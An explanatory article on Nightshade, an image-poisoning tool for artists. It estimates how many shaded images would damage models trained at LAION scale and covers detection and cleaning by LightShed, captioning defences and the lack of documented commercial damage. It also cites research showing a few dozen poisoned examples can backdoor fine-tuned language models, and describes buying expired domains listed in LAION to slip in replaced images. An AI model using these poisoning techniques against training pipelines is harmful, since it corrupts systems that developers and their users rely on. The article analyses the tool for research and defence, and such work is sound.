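For the model trained from scratch, the team added clean images related to a concept and measured how many shaded images were needed for a 90% success rate. That number rose in proportion to the number of clean images, at about 2% of it. The related images included those of neighbouring concepts, such as puppies and wolves for "dog".

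The paper doesn't apply this ratio to a company-sized dataset, but it gives concept frequencies for LAION-Aesthetic, a 600-million-image subset of LAION-5B. Multiplying them gives a rough idea of the scale.

| Concept | Share of images related to it | Related images in 600 million | 2% of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,440 |
| Fantasy | 0.047% | 282,000 | 5,640 |
| Dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,480 |
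| Face | 0.85% | 5.1 million | 102,000 |
| Portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | 394,000 |

These are extrapolations, because nobody has tested the 2% ratio on a dataset 600 times larger than the one in the experiment. If the ratio holds at that size, Zhao's "thousands" would be enough for "fantasy" but far too few for "portrait".

For a rare concept, getting shaded images into the training data is harder than producing them, since scrapers miss many pictures and companies discard others. At the lab's speed of 94 seconds per image, one good graphics card could shade 5,640 pictures in about six days. Breaking a whole model looks out of reach for artists. The 500 concepts in the from-scratch test took 50,000 shaded images, or 5% of the clean data, and the same share of 600 million images would be 30 million.

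Some evidence suggests that large datasets don't always dilute poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that when language models were fine-tuned, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples. This probably doesn't apply to Nightshade. Attacks of that kind usually teach a model to react to a trigger that rarely appears in clean data, whereas every clean picture of a dog counteracts the shaded ones. The Chicago team's own measurements show that Nightshade needs more poisoned images as the amount of clean data grows.

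### Zhao's and Zheng's answers

Zhao and Zheng don't expect one artist to damage a large model. On the University of Chicago podcast *Big Brains*, Zheng called Nightshade a "collective copyright protection" that has to work at scale. When the lab previewed the tool, Zhao had similarly argued that the more poisoned images a company scrapes, the more damage they do, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's copy of the MIT Technology Review article.

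One of the lab's experiments supports the idea that the effect can build up over time. The team poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 shaded images, then trained it on another 200,000 clean ones, and the attack success rate fell only to 84%. Poison from one update could therefore still affect the model when the next batch arrives.

Nightshade can affect large companies' models only if the companies keep collecting new pictures. Zhao said on the podcast that they must release a better model every six months or so to keep their investors, and will take anything that looks new. An artist could therefore replace a picture posted five years ago with a shaded version and expect scrapers to collect it. Shan was more cautious. He told Keegan he thought companies might pause scraping because they already had so much data, but would eventually have to resume to keep their models up to date.

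Replacing old pictures could work particularly well with LAION's collections, because anyone who uses its links downloads whatever is at those addresses at the time. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes how an attacker could exploit this by buying web domains that a LAION collection already lists, for a total of $1,000. In a simulation, 1,000 poisoned images among 400 million made a model misclassify one chosen picture 60% of the time. That is a much narrower goal than changing what a model draws for "dog", but it shows that replaced images can reach a training set.

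Zhao also argued in a 2024 interview that language models were reaching their peak, partly because there was not enough new data to keep improving them. They have improved a great deal since then. Companies may therefore depend less on fresh scraping than Zhao assumed, though progress in language models is weak evidence of how much art companies still collect.

Zheng also repeated the team's argument that Nightshade could raise the cost of unlicensed training. This could work even if few artists take part, because a company has to scan every picture to find the shaded ones. But a company will pay for scanning only if it thinks the threat is real, which depends on the untested numbers above.

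Zhao hoped the threat would also help sellers negotiate. He said many small websites now must either accept a small fee for their data or have companies take it for nothing. If much of the scraped data were poisoned, companies would need a reliable supply of clean images and might have to offer better terms.

### Filtering, and cleaning with LightShed

Shan's point that artists gain even when companies discard their shaded images matters only if companies can find those images. In the original paper, the filters found too few to make much difference. Shan and colleagues made 300 shaded images for each concept and first tried discarding the training examples on which a clean model made unusually large errors. This caught 47% of the shaded images and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. The remaining 159 shaded images were more than enough for the attack, and its success rate fell by less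 than 5%. In a 100,000-image update, this filter would remove about 10,000 clean images along with 141 shaded ones.

A standard check that the caption matches the image caught 47% of Nightshade images, compared with 89% of crudely mislabelled ones. The team noted that a company might do better with a filter customised for Nightshade, but left that for future work.

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built a detector specifically for such alterations. Nightshade's free release helped them, because anyone with the app can make as many shaded examples as they need to train a detector. In their tests, LightShed detected 99.98% of shaded images and flagged no clean ones. Wrongly discarding a few clean pictures from a much larger collection would do a company very little harm.

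The analysis by Martin and colleagues helps explain why detection works so well. Nightshade's changes are hard for people to see, but they form regular patterns that follow the picture's content. A detector can learn to recognise these patterns more easily than random noise.

LightShed also estimates the alteration and removes it, and according to the University of Cambridge, the cleaned images can be used for training again. A company could therefore find a shaded picture, clean it and train on it against the artist's wishes, which undermines the argument that filtering helps artists. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026), which covers image protections more generally, reports that people preferred the results of an ordinary image model to LightShed's, so cleaning may not require a specialised tool.

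Companies may not bother to clean shaded images while they are rare, because discarding them is simpler and has almost no downside. Artists may then still get the opt-out they wanted. If most new fantasy art were shaded, the poison would be stronger, but a company that wanted fantasy art would also have more reason to clean it. One commenter at the launch argued that shading ironically helps companies that want to avoid training on AI-generated images, because it mostly marks pictures as human work.

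Foerster and colleagues say they meant LightShed as a call for better protection and want to work on it with artists and other researchers. After an earlier attack on Glaze, the University of Chicago researchers called protection "an ongoing battle" and said they would improve their tools while artists updated the software and treated their pictures again. They did adjust Glaze, but they have not updated Nightshade since LightShed appeared. Even if they released a new version, treating a picture again would not change the copies that companies already hold.

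### Newer models and automatic captions

Nightshade relies on accurate captions. A shaded picture of a dog can poison a model if it is captioned "dog", but would lose that effect if a captioning program mistakenly wrote "cat". Some commenters at the launch misunderstood this and argued that Nightshade would fail because newer AI captioning programs could still describe shaded pictures correctly.

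Shan and colleagues tested whether better captions would stop the attack by replacing every caption in the training data with one from BLIP, an automatic captioning model. BLIP usually still named the poisoned concept or something related, and the attack success rate fell by less than 6%. Better captions alone are therefore a weak defence, though a captioning model that also recognised shading could help a company filter its data.

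The more serious question is whether a new generator's feature extractor responds to the altered pixels as the older ones did. The lab's tests are encouraging for artists, because the attack worked across four models with different designs. But a company could include shaded images in its extractor's training data to teach it to ignore the alterations. Shan acknowledged to Keegan that companies might find ways to make their models robust. No one seems to have published a test of Nightshade on the generators released since, so neither the team nor its critics can settle the question.

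### Evidence from the companies

In November 2023, Zhao told Michigan Public that Nightshade promised to break future AI models. Three years later, there is still no documented case of it damaging a commercial model. Millions of users would notice a severe effect on a common word, such as a popular generator repeatedly drawing cats when they asked for dogs. But they could easily miss slightly worse pictures of an uncommon subject, or blame them on something else.

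Companies have said very little. MIT Technology Review later asked the makers of DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion about Glaze and Nightshade, and only OpenAI replied, according to 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"*. Its spokesperson did not directly address data poisoning but said the company was always working to make its systems "more robust against this type of abuse". 80 Level took this reply as a sign that the tools work, but it is weak evidence because a company may prepare for an attack that has never succeeded.

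On the University of Chicago podcast, Zhao said he had been in touch with current and former employees of AI and technology companies, and that they were generally "not terribly happy". But he had also given talks at some AI companies and found many employees who supported the tools and disagreed with their leadership. People in the industry therefore know about Nightshade, but Zhao did not say that any of them had found damage in a model.

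A company that found damage would have little reason to announce it, especially while artists were suing over training data. It could also catch the problem before release and go back to an earlier version of the model, which Shan and colleagues consider one of the few practical remedies. The company would then lose time and money, but users would never see the poisoned model.
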